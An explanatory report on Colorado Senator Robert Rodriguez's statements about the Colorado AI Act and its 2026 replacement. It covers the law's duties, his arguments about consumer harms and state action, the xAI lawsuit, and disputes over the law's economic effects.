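# Robert Rodriguez's public statements on AI regulation

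## Who is Robert Rodriguez, and where has he spoken about AI?

Robert Rodriguez is a Democrat from Denver and the majority leader of the Colorado Senate. He sponsored Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, which in May 2024 made Colorado the first American state with a broad law on how organisations may use AI to make decisions about people. Its duties never came into force. The legislature delayed them in 2025, and in May 2026 it replaced the act with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which Rodriguez also sponsored. Over those two years he explained and defended the policy in hearings, at press events, on panels and on podcasts, often to lawyers, business people and other legislators.

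Voters first elected Rodriguez to the Colorado Senate in 2018 and re-elected him in 2022. Before that, he was vice chair of the Denver Democratic Party and director of business management at Independence House, an organisation his father founded to help offenders re-enter society. His Senate colleagues chose him as majority leader on 8 September 2023 (The Colorado Sun, 2023) and again in November 2024. He had earlier chaired the Senate's business, labour and technology committee, according to the biography with Mayer Brown's *A Conversation With Senator Rodriguez About Colorado's Landmark AI Law* (2024). Colorado limits senators to two consecutive four-year terms, so he could not run for re-election in 2026 and leaves the Senate in January 2027.

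The majority leader holds the chamber's second-highest post, decides who sits on its committees and manages its daily calendar. Rodriguez introduced the AI bill on 10 April 2024, four weeks before the session ended. A sponsor without that post would probably have struggled to advance such a contested bill so late in the session.

### From privacy law to AI law

Rodriguez came to AI through data privacy. In 2021 he sponsored the Colorado Privacy Act, the third comprehensive state consumer privacy law. Byte Back, a law-firm blog on privacy, reported from a March 2024 panel that he found California's law too complicated and Nevada's too lenient. He instead worked from a bill then being developed in Washington state, which he thought was the most balanced. The Colorado law took three years, including a year in which the attorney general's office wrote detailed rules.

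He took much the same approach to AI. He started from a text that legislators elsewhere had already debated, passed it early, and left time for rules and amendments before it took effect. At the AI bill's first hearing, he cited the privacy law as the precedent, and The Colorado Sun (2024) quoted him telling the committee that it would have "another year to come back and do tweaks".

Rodriguez also gained his closest ally, Connecticut state senator James Maroney, through the privacy law. Maroney, a Democrat, had been trying to pass his own privacy bill and contacted Rodriguez to ask how Colorado had managed it. Connecticut passed Maroney's bill in 2022. In 2024, Rodriguez in turn carried a children's privacy bill that drew on a 2023 Connecticut law.

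These exchanges grew into a multistate group of legislators who wanted to learn about AI and agree on common definitions. Its start is hard to date. A later post on Byte Back puts it in the summer of 2023, while Pluribus News' *Colorado senator defends landmark AI law, open to refinements before 2026* has the group meeting from that autumn. In Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026), a podcast episode from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, Rodriguez recalled that talk of AI began in 2022. All three accounts would fit if informal talk began in 2022 and organised meetings in 2023.

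Accounts of the group's size also differ. Byte Back describes lawmakers from nearly thirty states, led by Maroney, meeting seven times in sessions facilitated by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Rodriguez spoke of about 30 legislators from both parties. He said they still meet every two weeks, now with moderators from Princeton, and have moved on to chatbots, data centres and pricing algorithms.

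In April 2024, Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues (2024) reported in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* that Maroney had complained about articles accusing him and a Texas colleague of peddling bills written by industry. Maroney said industry was spending money to defeat the legislation, and that the group had also worked with academics and civil society.

Maroney and Rodriguez coordinated their drafting before the 2024 sessions opened. Maroney filed Connecticut SB 2 in early February. Byte Back found that the bill Rodriguez filed in April largely tracked the then-current version of SB 2, with a few Colorado additions, including authority for the attorney general to write rules. Legislators in Virginia and Vermont introduced versions of the same template. Rodriguez has said that some definitions came from the European Union's AI Act.

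Rodriguez brought an amendment to his first hearing, on 24 April, that added Connecticut's revisions of its own bill, SB 2, to Colorado's bill. The Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 that same day, but the bill died in the state's House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Colorado had meant to be one of several states with matching laws, but it became the only one.

### What the 2024 law required

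The enacted text, the Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), is narrower than the bill Rodriguez introduced. Legislators cut a section on general-purpose AI models and removed criminal justice remedies and "essential" goods and services from the list of covered decisions.

The law placed duties on developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and on deployers, who use high-risk ones. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident obtained education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms.

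The law's reach depended largely on the term "substantial factor", which meant anything an AI system generated that assisted in the decision and could alter its outcome. An employer who let software score applicants, then used those scores to choose by hand, would still have been using a high-risk system. The act left out software for narrow procedural tasks. It also left out everyday tools such as spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters, unless they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

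Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as age, race, disability, sex, religion or limited English proficiency. A company that met the act's specific requirements, and any rules from the attorney general, received a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, so the state would have had to prove otherwise.

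A hiring program shows how those requirements fitted together:

1. The developer gives the employer documents on the program's purpose, its known limits, the kinds of data used in training and the tests done for bias. It also publishes a summary of its high-risk systems.
2. The employer sets up a risk management programme, guided by a recognised standard such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.
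3. The employer completes an impact assessment, the deployer's version of a risk assessment. This sets out what the program is for, what data goes in, what comes out, how it might discriminate and what the employer has done about it. The employer repeats the exercise every year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification.
4. Before the decision, the employer tells the applicant that an AI system will play a part in it.
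5. If the answer is no, the employer gives the main reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of the data. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and can appeal, to a human being where that is technically feasible.
6. If the employer discovers that the program has discriminated, it informs the attorney general within 90 days. Developers had a similar duty to report to the attorney general and to their known customers.

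A separate rule covered all AI systems meant to interact with consumers, not just high-risk ones. These systems had to come with a disclosure that they were AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff did not need a risk programme, an impact assessment or a public statement on their website if they did not train the system on their own data and met some further conditions. They still had to take reasonable care, give notice, and allow correction and appeal. Insurers and banks could comply with the act by following comparable rules that already governed them.

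Only the attorney general could enforce the act. It created no private right of action, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it, although it did not affect existing legal claims. Companies did not have to file their assessments with the state routinely, but the attorney general could demand them. According to Bedayn and colleagues, labour unions and academics objected in April 2024 that this relied too heavily on companies to report themselves.

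Companies also had a defence if they found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. On the Troutman podcast, Rodriguez described this defence as protection for a company that notifies the attorney general and fixes its error, but he left out the statute's requirement to comply with a recognised risk management framework. He also mentioned law enforcement among the covered uses, but the enacted list does not include it.

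### Timeline

The Colorado General Assembly's bill page, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the 2024 votes. Colorado Politics' *Colorado Senate introduces bill aimed at fixing 2024 artificial intelligence* (2025) and KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) cover the 2025 attempts to revise the law.

- **24 April 2024:** The Senate Judiciary Committee approves SB 24-205 by 3 votes to 2.
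- **3 May 2024:** The Senate passes it, 23 to 11.
- **8 May 2024:** The House passes it, 41 to 22, and the Senate accepts the House's changes on the last day of the session.
- **17 May 2024:** Governor Jared Polis signs it, with reservations. Its duties are to start on 1 February 2026.
- **Late April 2025:** Rodriguez introduces SB 25-318 to amend the law. It does not pass.
- **August 2025:** A special session moves the start date to 30 June 2026.
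- **1 May 2026:** Rodriguez introduces SB 26-189.
- **14 May 2026:** Polis signs SB 26-189, which repeals and replaces the 2024 law. Most of its duties start on 1 January 2027.

### The record of his remarks

The transcript of the Troutman podcast is the most useful single document because it gives his answers at length and in order. But it is machine-generated, and the firm warns of errors. Maroney appears as "Senator Meroni", and what must be Senate Bill 205 appears as "Incentive 205". Errors like these are easy to correct, but a missing "not" would be harder to spot, so the audio is the more reliable source where the exact wording matters.

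The conversation was also recorded before its air date of 8 January 2026, probably in late November or early December 2025. One speaker says the next legislative session is about six weeks away, and Colorado's sessions open in January.

Press accounts of the April 2024 hearing quote Rodriguez in slightly different words, though the meaning is the same. In The Colorado Sun, he says that the bill "isn't about changing the world right now". News From The States' *Colorado lawmakers consider landmark artificial intelligence regulations*, a Colorado Newsline report, has "isn't trying to change the world right now" and adds a sentence about people increasingly not knowing when they are dealing with AI. The Sun also gives the bill's proposed start date as January 2026, while Newsline gives October 2025. The legislature records its committee hearings, so the official audio could settle the wording.

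Other early remarks are publicly available only in fragments. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers target AI, social media and online data* (2024) quotes him twice, from a briefing for reporters. Byte Back's report on the March 2024 panel, hosted by the law firm Husch Blackwell, mixes quotation with paraphrase, so not all of its wording is his.

Three podcasts may be available only as audio, because their public pages describe the conversations without transcribing them: POLITICO's *How did Colorado pass an AI law?* (2024), the Mayer Brown episode, and Colorado Chamber's *What's Colorado's Plan for Regulating Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). Part of the Chamber interview is available in writing, since TSS Colorado's *Rodriguez introduces new AI bill, drawing kudos from business and consumer groups* draws on it. A Newsline story, which Westword republished, covers his committee remarks the next day.

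| Date | Venue | Type | What is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2024 | Husch Blackwell | Law-firm panel | Summary with some quotations, Byte Back |
| 18 April 2024 | Joint event with legislators from other states | News conference | Quotation, Bedayn and colleagues |
| April 2024 | State Capitol reporters | Press briefing | Two quotations, Axios |
| 24 April 2024 | Senate Judiciary Committee | Hearing | Reports, The Colorado Sun and News From The States |
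| 23 May 2024 | POLITICO Tech | Podcast, 17 minutes | Description, audio |
| 23 May 2024 | Pluribus Spotlight | Online event | Report with quotations, Pluribus News |
| 18 July 2024 | Mayer Brown | Law-firm podcast | Description, audio |
| Late April 2025 | Colorado Politics | Press comments on SB 25-318 | News report |
| 8 January 2026 | Regulatory Oversight (Troutman) | Law-firm podcast | Machine-made transcript, audio |
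| 4 May 2026 | Colorado Chamber Office Hours | Business-group podcast | Description, audio, TSS Colorado story |
| 5 May 2026 | Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee | Hearing | News report, Westword |

The choice of venues probably skews the record. Three of the longer conversations were with law firms and one was with the state chamber of commerce. Their audiences wanted to know what compliance would cost, which gave Rodriguez, as a sponsor, good reason to stress how modest his demands were. The list includes no comparable long interview with a consumer group or a union.

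Records of two other events do not establish that Rodriguez spoke at them. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, includes a page about him, *Senator Rodriguez*, in the highlights of its 2024 summit. The page appears under "Speakers & Attendees" and contains only a biography, so he may have attended without speaking. The other event was a legislators' panel on 19 September 2025 at a Boston conference held by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The agenda, IAPP's *The Seatbelt Sign is On* (2025), lists Maroney and the Virginia delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado as speakers, but not Rodriguez.

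Searches also turn up no interview with him by Colorado Public Radio. Its main story on the 2024 law, which Michigan Public ran as *In writing the country's most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness*, quotes his House co-sponsors, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel. Their warnings about hiring and firing by algorithm are sometimes close to his own.

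## What harms does he say AI causes, and why does he want states to act?

Rodriguez usually describes everyday harms, in which software helps an organisation turn someone down for a job, a loan, a flat or insurance cover for treatment. The applicant does not know that software played a part, cannot see what information it used, and cannot correct any errors in it. In May 2026, when the Senate passed the bill that replaced his 2024 law, he said in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that such people "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision" and to have a chance to correct mistakes. His examples were housing, jobs, health care and insurance rates that "mysteriously skyrocket".

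He expects these systems to go wrong. On the Regulatory Oversight podcast, he said they were new and still learning, and he summed up the problem as "bad data in, bad data out". At the Pluribus News event in May 2024, he called the technology "really cool" but argued that anyone who builds a product should be accountable for it.

### Consumer protection and discrimination

This account combines two complaints that call for different remedies: a decision can be wrong about a person, and a system can be unfair to a group. A tenant whose file contains someone else's eviction can spot the mistake once the landlord shows her the data. But a job applicant whom a program marks down for her age may find every fact in her file correct, and only a test across many applicants would show that the program marks down other older applicants too. The 2024 law's notices and appeals suited the tenant's problem,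 and its risk assessments suited the job applicant's.

In spring 2024 Rodriguez focused on discrimination. He said in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Rodriguez’s Bill to Establish Standards for Use of Artificial Intelligence* that many algorithms "have biases baked in", and he said at the bill's first hearing that it provided accountability for bias and discrimination. On the podcast, recorded in late 2025, he called the same law "a disclosure and transparency bill with some risk-based assessments". David Stauss, a privacy lawyer who appeared alongside him, said the law was, at its core, about algorithmic discrimination. By May 2026 Rodriguez was describing its replacement on the Colorado Chamber's podcast as "more just like a notice bill", TSS Colorado reported.

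Rodriguez seldom mentions civil rights by name. The phrase appears once in the coverage of the 2024 hearing, where News From The States quoted him listing it with telecommunications and copyright among the areas of law that AI affects. In a joint press release, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), he spoke of "protecting the rights and dignity of every Coloradan", then turned to innovation and consumer protection. His House co-sponsor, Manny Rutinel, was more direct in the same release, saying that hidden algorithms could carry racism, sexism and ableism into the future.

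Rodriguez's case for regulating AI is mainly about consumer protection. He talks mostly about notice, accuracy and correction, the same terms used in the privacy law he sponsored in 2021. He thinks discrimination is the most serious harm a careless system can cause, but the text of the 2024 law emphasized it more than his later descriptions of the law do. His business and law-firm audiences may partly explain the shift.

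Rodriguez's other consumer theme is trust. He told the Chamber podcast that "technology should be built on trust" and that polls show most people think government regulates AI too little. An August 2023 Pew Research survey, cited in press coverage of his first hearing, found that over half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. The survey fits his general point, but it measured unease about AI, not support for any particular law.

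### The UnitedHealth and iTutorGroup cases

Westword's *Colorado Legislators Advance Bill to Require Labels for AI-Generated Content* reports that, at the hearing on 24 April 2024, Rodriguez pointed to UnitedHealth, the health insurer, for allegedly denying care with an AI system that had a 90 per cent error rate, and to iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, for programming recruitment software to reject older applicants. "Allegedly" may be the reporter's word. Westword quoted him directly as calling the cases examples of "the ways AI has caused harm".

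The 90 per cent figure comes from the *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023), which the estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, filed in federal court in Minnesota. Both patients had Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the federal health programme for older people. The estates allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to decide when to stop paying for rehabilitation. The program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million others, and predicts a discharge date. Staff allegedly had to keep nursing-home stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length or face discipline. Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care on 20 July, after covering less than three weeks of it, and rejected his family's appeal.

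The plaintiffs allege that over 90 per cent of denials are reversed when patients challenge them, and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. They make the first claim "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but have not yet proved it. On those numbers, patients would challenge 20 of every 10,000 denials and win at least 18 times. The plaintiffs did not measure how often nH Predict was wrong, and the reversal rate does not cover the other 9,980 denials. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who do not.

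The 0.2 per cent is also shaky, because the plaintiffs took it from a study of a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole turned down 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of those refusals and won more than 80 per cent of the appeals. Refusing advance approval is not quite the same as cutting off a nursing-home stay, but the figures suggest that high reversal rates are common among these insurers with or without nH Predict. "90 per cent error rate" is therefore a poor description of the software. The figures do support the more modest claim that many refusals are overturned on appeal and that most patients never appeal.

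UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions and that the suit has no merit. No court has yet settled the point. Potter reports that the case survived a major challenge, and in August 2026 the two sides were still disputing documents and a new defence UnitedHealth wanted to add. Expert reports and motions on whether the case can proceed as a class action were still to come, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026).

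The case gives mixed support for a new law. It has little to do with discrimination, because the plaintiffs complain that a program overrode doctors, and they rely on existing law, including breach of contract. They do allege that UnitedHealth refused to give patients their nH Predict reports, saying the reports were proprietary. This is very close to the secrecy Rodriguez describes, and a duty to explain the decision would help with that. But federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, so a Colorado statute might not have applied to Lokken's case.

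The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, sued iTutorGroup in 2022. The agency alleged that the company had set its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that this had shut out more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States. iTutorGroup settled in 2023 for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the facts.

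According to the agency, the software followed a rule about birth dates that somebody had written, rather than one it had learned. A spreadsheet could have done the same. Federal law already covered the case, because it has banned age discrimination in hiring since 1967. The case shows how hard such a rule is to detect. One applicant discovered it only because she applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. Notice and a statement of reasons might have exposed the rule sooner. An impact assessment might have too, although an employer that knowingly writes an illegal rule is unlikely to document it candidly.

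Neither case shows bias that a system learned from its data, which is the harm that "baked in" suggests and that testing is best suited to find. News From The States gave a better example in its own account of the hearing, describing a hiring algorithm that favours men because it selects for words more common on men's résumés. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the vendor may not know until someone tests the system.

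### Manipulation, chatbots and prices

Some of Rodriguez's worries go beyond decisions about jobs and loans. At the 2024 hearing, he explained why Colorado could not wait another year by citing the amount of information AI can extract and its use "to manipulate people and to harm people". He did not say who would do the manipulating or how. The 2024 law did little to address manipulation apart from requiring that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system.

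On the podcast, he said he expected chatbots to be the biggest AI topic of 2026, citing lawsuits and harms to children. He also asked whether chatbots that offer psychotherapy should need a licence or approval from the Food and Drug Administration, as a medical product would. These were questions for legislators, and he did not propose answers. Consistent with his forecast, Colorado passed a law on conversational AI services in 2026, and the state is now writing rules for it together with those for SB 26-189.

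He also expected pricing to return as a subject, and mentioned surge pricing and software that recommends rents to landlords. Critics fear the software lets competing landlords raise rents together by feeding their data to the same program. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined a lawsuit over the software and supported a state bill, which Governor Jared Polis vetoed.

Rodriguez described the 2024 law as a "chassis", a common base of assessments and disclosure on which legislators could build separate laws for employment, finance and other industries. His agenda is therefore broader than his bill, but it still concerns harm to individuals from products already on sale. None of his remarks available in writing addresses catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as loss of human control or help with building weapons, though he may have mentioned it in the audio-only podcasts.

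### Why states, and why now

Rodriguez wants states to act soon because he thinks delay makes AI harder to regulate. He told reporters in April 2024 that AI "gets more ingrained and it's harder to control and understand" with each year of delay, Axios reported. Stauss made a related point about businesses on the podcast, saying that legislators left data brokers, the companies that trade in personal data, alone for so long that new rules may drive many of them out of the market.

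Opponents draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. At the 2024 hearing, Michael McReynolds of the Governor's Office of Information Technology warned that a rule that seems sensible now could soon be obsolete or counterproductive. Rodriguez's habit of passing a framework early and amending it later works only if the first version is sound enough to keep in the meantime.

Rodriguez thinks states should regulate AI because of what has happened with privacy in Congress, which has considered several general privacy bills and passed none. He said these bills always fail over pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, because California will not give up the protections it has built, and he expects the same with AI. He also thinks AI rules depend on privacy rules, since people cannot correct the data behind a decision without a right to see and change it.

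Rodriguez got some details wrong. He said 27 or 28 states had a privacy framework, when the usual count of comprehensive laws was about 20. He also said the federal children's privacy law predated the internet, although Congress passed it in 1998 specifically to govern websites. His main point still holds, because the United States has no general federal privacy law and many Americans have general privacy rights only because their states acted.

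The usual objection to state regulation is that companies operating nationally must reconcile a "patchwork" of fifty different sets of rules. Polis signed the 2024 law but raised this objection in his signing letter. The Colorado Sun quoted his concern that state-by-state regulation could dampen innovation and competition, and he wanted a single national approach.

Rodriguez said he had heard the same predictions about privacy and they did not come true. He said companies find the strictest state rule and apply it everywhere because that is easier. His example was the cookie notice, which Coloradans saw on websites before their state required anything similar.

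European law did much to spread cookie notices, which weakens the example. The argument also works only if a company can satisfy every state by obeying the strictest one. Stauss, who largely shares Rodriguez's view of privacy law, said on the same podcast that this fails for children's privacy, where a company may have to choose between one state's rule and another's. Where the argument does hold, critics can object that one legislature is setting policy for people in the other 49 states, who never voted for it.

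Rodriguez would accept a federal law if it were "a floor versus a ceiling", meaning a national minimum that states could exceed rather than a limit on what they could require. Such a law would give people in every state some protection, but businesses would not get the single set of rules they want, because states could still add different requirements. He relied on the multistate group of legislators to keep those differences small, and the failure of Connecticut's matching bill set that plan back.

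He objects most strongly to a moratorium that would ban state AI laws with no federal law to replace them. He said Congress would then have no incentive to act unless some major harm occurred. This is probably his best argument, because Polis's case for uniformity depends on Congress writing a national standard, and its record on privacy gives little reason to expect one soon.

### The executive order and the xAI lawsuit

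In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws and named Colorado's, according to *Colorado Act Legislation*, a briefing by the law firm Taft. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Earlier attempts to pre-empt them through Congress had failed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, the administration has to rely on lawsuits, federal funding and pressure on Congress. In March 2026 it added a National AI Legislative Framework, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* treats as part of the same campaign.

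When Rodriguez discussed the order on the podcast, it was still only a plan described in news reports. According to those reports, it would target "onerous" state laws, and he questioned that word. He said his bill required a risk assessment and asked, "Is that onerous?" This understated the 2024 law, which required much more than that. His stronger argument was that every new administration could redefine "onerous", which would give companies no more certainty than the states do. Federal policy had already changed direction once, when the Trump administration rolled back President Biden's order on AI, which had addressed algorithmic discrimination.

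Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser on 9 April 2026. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* sets out the claims and the docket. The company argues that the 2024 law would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to promote the state's views on contested subjects such as racial justice. It also relies on the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses. The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempts uses of AI that "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and xAI argues that this exemption wrote discrimination into the law.

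The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. It argues that the anti-discrimination law would cause discrimination, because companies would fear liability whenever a system's results differed between groups and would adjust the system by race or sex until the differences went away.

Rodriguez thinks the suit has no merit, in TSS Colorado's paraphrase, and expects courts to uphold states' right to protect their residents from AI. He said he had not shaped SB 26-189 to meet the federal objections. His answer addresses only part of the case, because a state can have the right to regulate a product and still do so in a way that restricts speech or treats people unequally. xAI and the government rely most on claims of that kind. Colorado has a better reply in the text of the 2024 law, which covered only *unlawful* differential treatment or impact. The diversity exemption is harder to defend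 against an equal protection claim.

No judge has ruled on any of this. On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge put the case on hold at the parties' request and barred Weiser from enforcing the 2024 law, or any replacement passed in the same session, over conduct up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The order doesn't limit the pause to xAI, though Jenner & Block describe it as protecting xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported it as a pause of the whole law.

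The court's order requires the company to request its injunction within 28 days of the final adoption of Colorado's rules, not of the repeal of the 2024 law, as Taft counts it. Those rules were still in draft on 26 October, when the US Chamber of Commerce objected that parts of them diverged needlessly from federal and other states' frameworks (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). As of mid-November 2026 the case was still open but on hold, and the only new business on the docket since April was a lawyer's withdrawal. Unless the court changes its order, SB 26-189 will take effect on 1 January 2027 while Weiser is still barred from enforcing it.

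The federal campaign has continued despite the repeal. In July 2026, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal again singled out the 2024 law, which had already been repealed. xAI may find the replacement, SB 26-189, harder to attack because it excludes general chatbots whose makers do not intend them for consequential decisions and prohibit that use. That exclusion could well cover Grok.

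## How does he answer the charge that his law stifles innovation?

xAI attacks the 2024 law as unconstitutional, but its critics in Colorado's own technology industry have mostly attacked it as bad for business. They argue that AI is changing too fast to regulate and that the law's definitions catch ordinary software. They also say it would make companies spend money on lawyers instead of developers, and that startups would leave.

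More than 100 people in the industry made much of this case in a letter to Rodriguez in April 2024, the week of the first hearing. According to News From The States, they wrote that the bill ignored the "technological reality" of AI, would burden small businesses and could drive them out of the state. They wanted a task force instead. Kyle Shannon, who runs the Denver video company Storyvine, told the hearing that AI was changing every week, as the web had in the mid-1990s, when a bill like this would have been stifling. According to The Colorado Sun, Michael Boucher, founder of Santa Technologies, said the bill regulated tools rather than the harm people do with them. He thought a faked picture would upset Taylor Swift just as much if someone had made it with ordinary photo-editing software.

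The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, wrote to Governor Jared Polis the day before he signed the bill. In the letter, which The Colorado Sun obtained, the association said the definition of AI could describe all software. It also objected to a late amendment that let people appeal adverse decisions, arguing that applicants could appeal any refusal they disliked because they could not know whether discrimination had caused it.

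Jon Nordmark, head of the software company Iterate.ai, warned the hearing about cost: "We'd probably be letting go of software developers to get lawyers." The Sum & Substance, the same news site as TSS Colorado, quoted him in *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill*. Kelly Kinnebrew, founder of the AI life-coaching platform Minerva, said her company might have to leave Colorado.

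*Colorado becomes first state to try to regulate AI's hidden role* (Bedayn, 2024) reported that large companies were more or less on board, while smaller Colorado firms said only giants could manage the requirements. Microsoft and IBM still largely supported the law that October, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Law Splits Tech Companies as Officials Mull Changes* (2024). This split helps the critics' case, because a risk programme may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, which can spread the expense over many more customers. The law could therefore have protected established companies from new rivals.

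Some of the April testimony concerned provisions that legislators later dropped. Shannon had asked whether a passage would need a label if AI had completed one of its sentences, but the enacted law did not require labels on AI-generated content. Logan Cerkovnik, founder of Thumper AI, had called the bill a de facto ban on releasing open-source models. Cerkovnik (2024) later thanked Rodriguez for his amendments in *CO Senate Bill 24-205 Comments* and said the bill no longer affected Thumper, or most generative AI startups outside high-risk areas. The remaining dispute was mainly about software used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters.

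### Did companies leave or hire less?

There is no good public evidence so far that any company moved or hired less because of the law. Its duties never took effect, so companies could only have reacted to what they expected from it. Amy de La Lama, a privacy lawyer in Boulder, told The Colorado Sun (2025) that she was not seeing clients rush to prepare for it the way they had for data privacy laws.

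Critics most often cite Palantir, the data analysis company, which moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area in February 2026. Complete Colorado's *Palantir’s sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado* (2026), by a fellow at a free-market think tank, argues that the company's annual report gave the law as the reason for the move. But in the sentence it quotes, Palantir says only that Colorado had passed an AI law resembling the European Union's. PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says only that Palantir listed the law as a potential burden. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported no reason for the move, though it noted local protests over Palantir's work for immigration enforcement. The law may have contributed to the move, but the public record does not establish that it did.

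The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *New Report Tracks Colorado Company Relocations, Lost Opportunities to Other States* (2026) is no more conclusive. It lists 98 relocations or missed opportunities since 2019, including 27 in 2025, and links them to more than 13,600 lost jobs. It mentions tax and regulatory policies among the reasons, but not the AI law. Ten of the companies chose California, so the list is weak evidence that companies are simply leaving to avoid regulation.

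The Colorado Sun (2026) found that some cases on the list had little to do with Colorado policy. The cheesemaker Leprino had replaced an ageing plant in California with one in Texas, and the solar manufacturer Meyer Burger had dropped plans for a Colorado Springs factory after a key customer went bankrupt. The state's economic development office countered by citing 160 companies that had chosen Colorado since 2019 and were projected to create nearly 43,000 jobs. That count is also favourable, because it relies on projections and covers only companies that used a state tax incentive.

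The most alarming forecast, *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), was written for the Common Sense Institute, a free-enterprise research group. It estimated that the law could leave Colorado with 30,359 fewer jobs and $5.5 billion less output in 2030. It started from a study of venture capital in Europe after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. If Colorado's venture investment fell by 17 per cent, as the number of European deals had, the state would have 328 fewer jobs. If it fell by 39.6 per cent, like the amount raised in an average European deal, the loss would be 764 jobs. The forecast reached 30,359 by assuming that the law would also cut the whole technology sector's contribution to growth by about 40 per cent. The European study does not support that assumption, because it measured venture deals.

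Shannon was still based in Denver when he cited the forecast in an opinion piece for The Colorado Sun (2026) and wrote that the chamber's report showed the law had helped start a "tech-exodus". Dan Caruso, an investor who speaks for many of the law's opponents, said he had no plans to leave. Kinnebrew was still working in Boulder in 2025, according to *Tech industry outcry stalls Colorado’s AI law* (Richard, 2025), and she welcomed that year's proposed exemptions for startups.

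Brianna Titone, who sponsored the law in the House, calls the threats to leave "a scare tactic". But the companies may have been sincere and waited because of the delays. These counts also would not include an investor who chose a startup in Texas without announcing it.

### "Really asking them to try"

Rodriguez's main reply is that the law required little beyond responsible practice. At the April 2024 hearing, he described its duties as things "AI companies already should be doing". He told reporters that technology would always be biased and that companies should "Fix it and report it", according to Denver7. On a January 2026 episode of the Regulatory Oversight podcast, he said he struggled to understand the industry's resistance because the law was "really asking them to try".

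That fairly describes the law's central duty of reasonable care, which depends on a company's effort rather than perfect results. Margot Kaminski, a University of Colorado law professor who served on the state's AI task force, also thought the legal obligations were "not actually that onerous". But the law also required specific tasks, such as yearly assessments, notices and reports to the attorney general. A company that tried hard to avoid bias but skipped its assessment would still have broken the law.

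Rodriguez's reply is more convincing for developers than for deployers. A company that sells hiring software should already test it for bias, but one that buys it may never have thought there was anything to test. Chris Erickson, co-founder of the investment firm Range Ventures, told Colorado Politics that businesses using AI to screen résumés would need a risk management system, and that some would stop using the software because of the cost.

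Nordmark's company, Iterate.ai, had about 100 staff, four vacancies and more than 4,600 active applications, some of them from LinkedIn, which uses AI to match people with jobs. He feared that 2,000 rejected applicants might ask for an explanation. But if AI had been a substantial factor in the rejections, the law would have required the company to give every rejected applicant a statement of reasons, whether or not they asked. Lawyers consulted by The Colorado Sun expected the job-matching service to handle appeals, which would have reduced the company's work but not eliminated it.

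Rodriguez answers the complaint about speed by calling the law a "chassis" for later ones. He told the 2024 hearing that he wanted a base of "common-sense" rules that could adapt as the technology changed. He thought the long rulemaking period would serve the same purpose as a task force without the delay. A month later he told Pluribus News that the law was never meant to be "the end all, be all".

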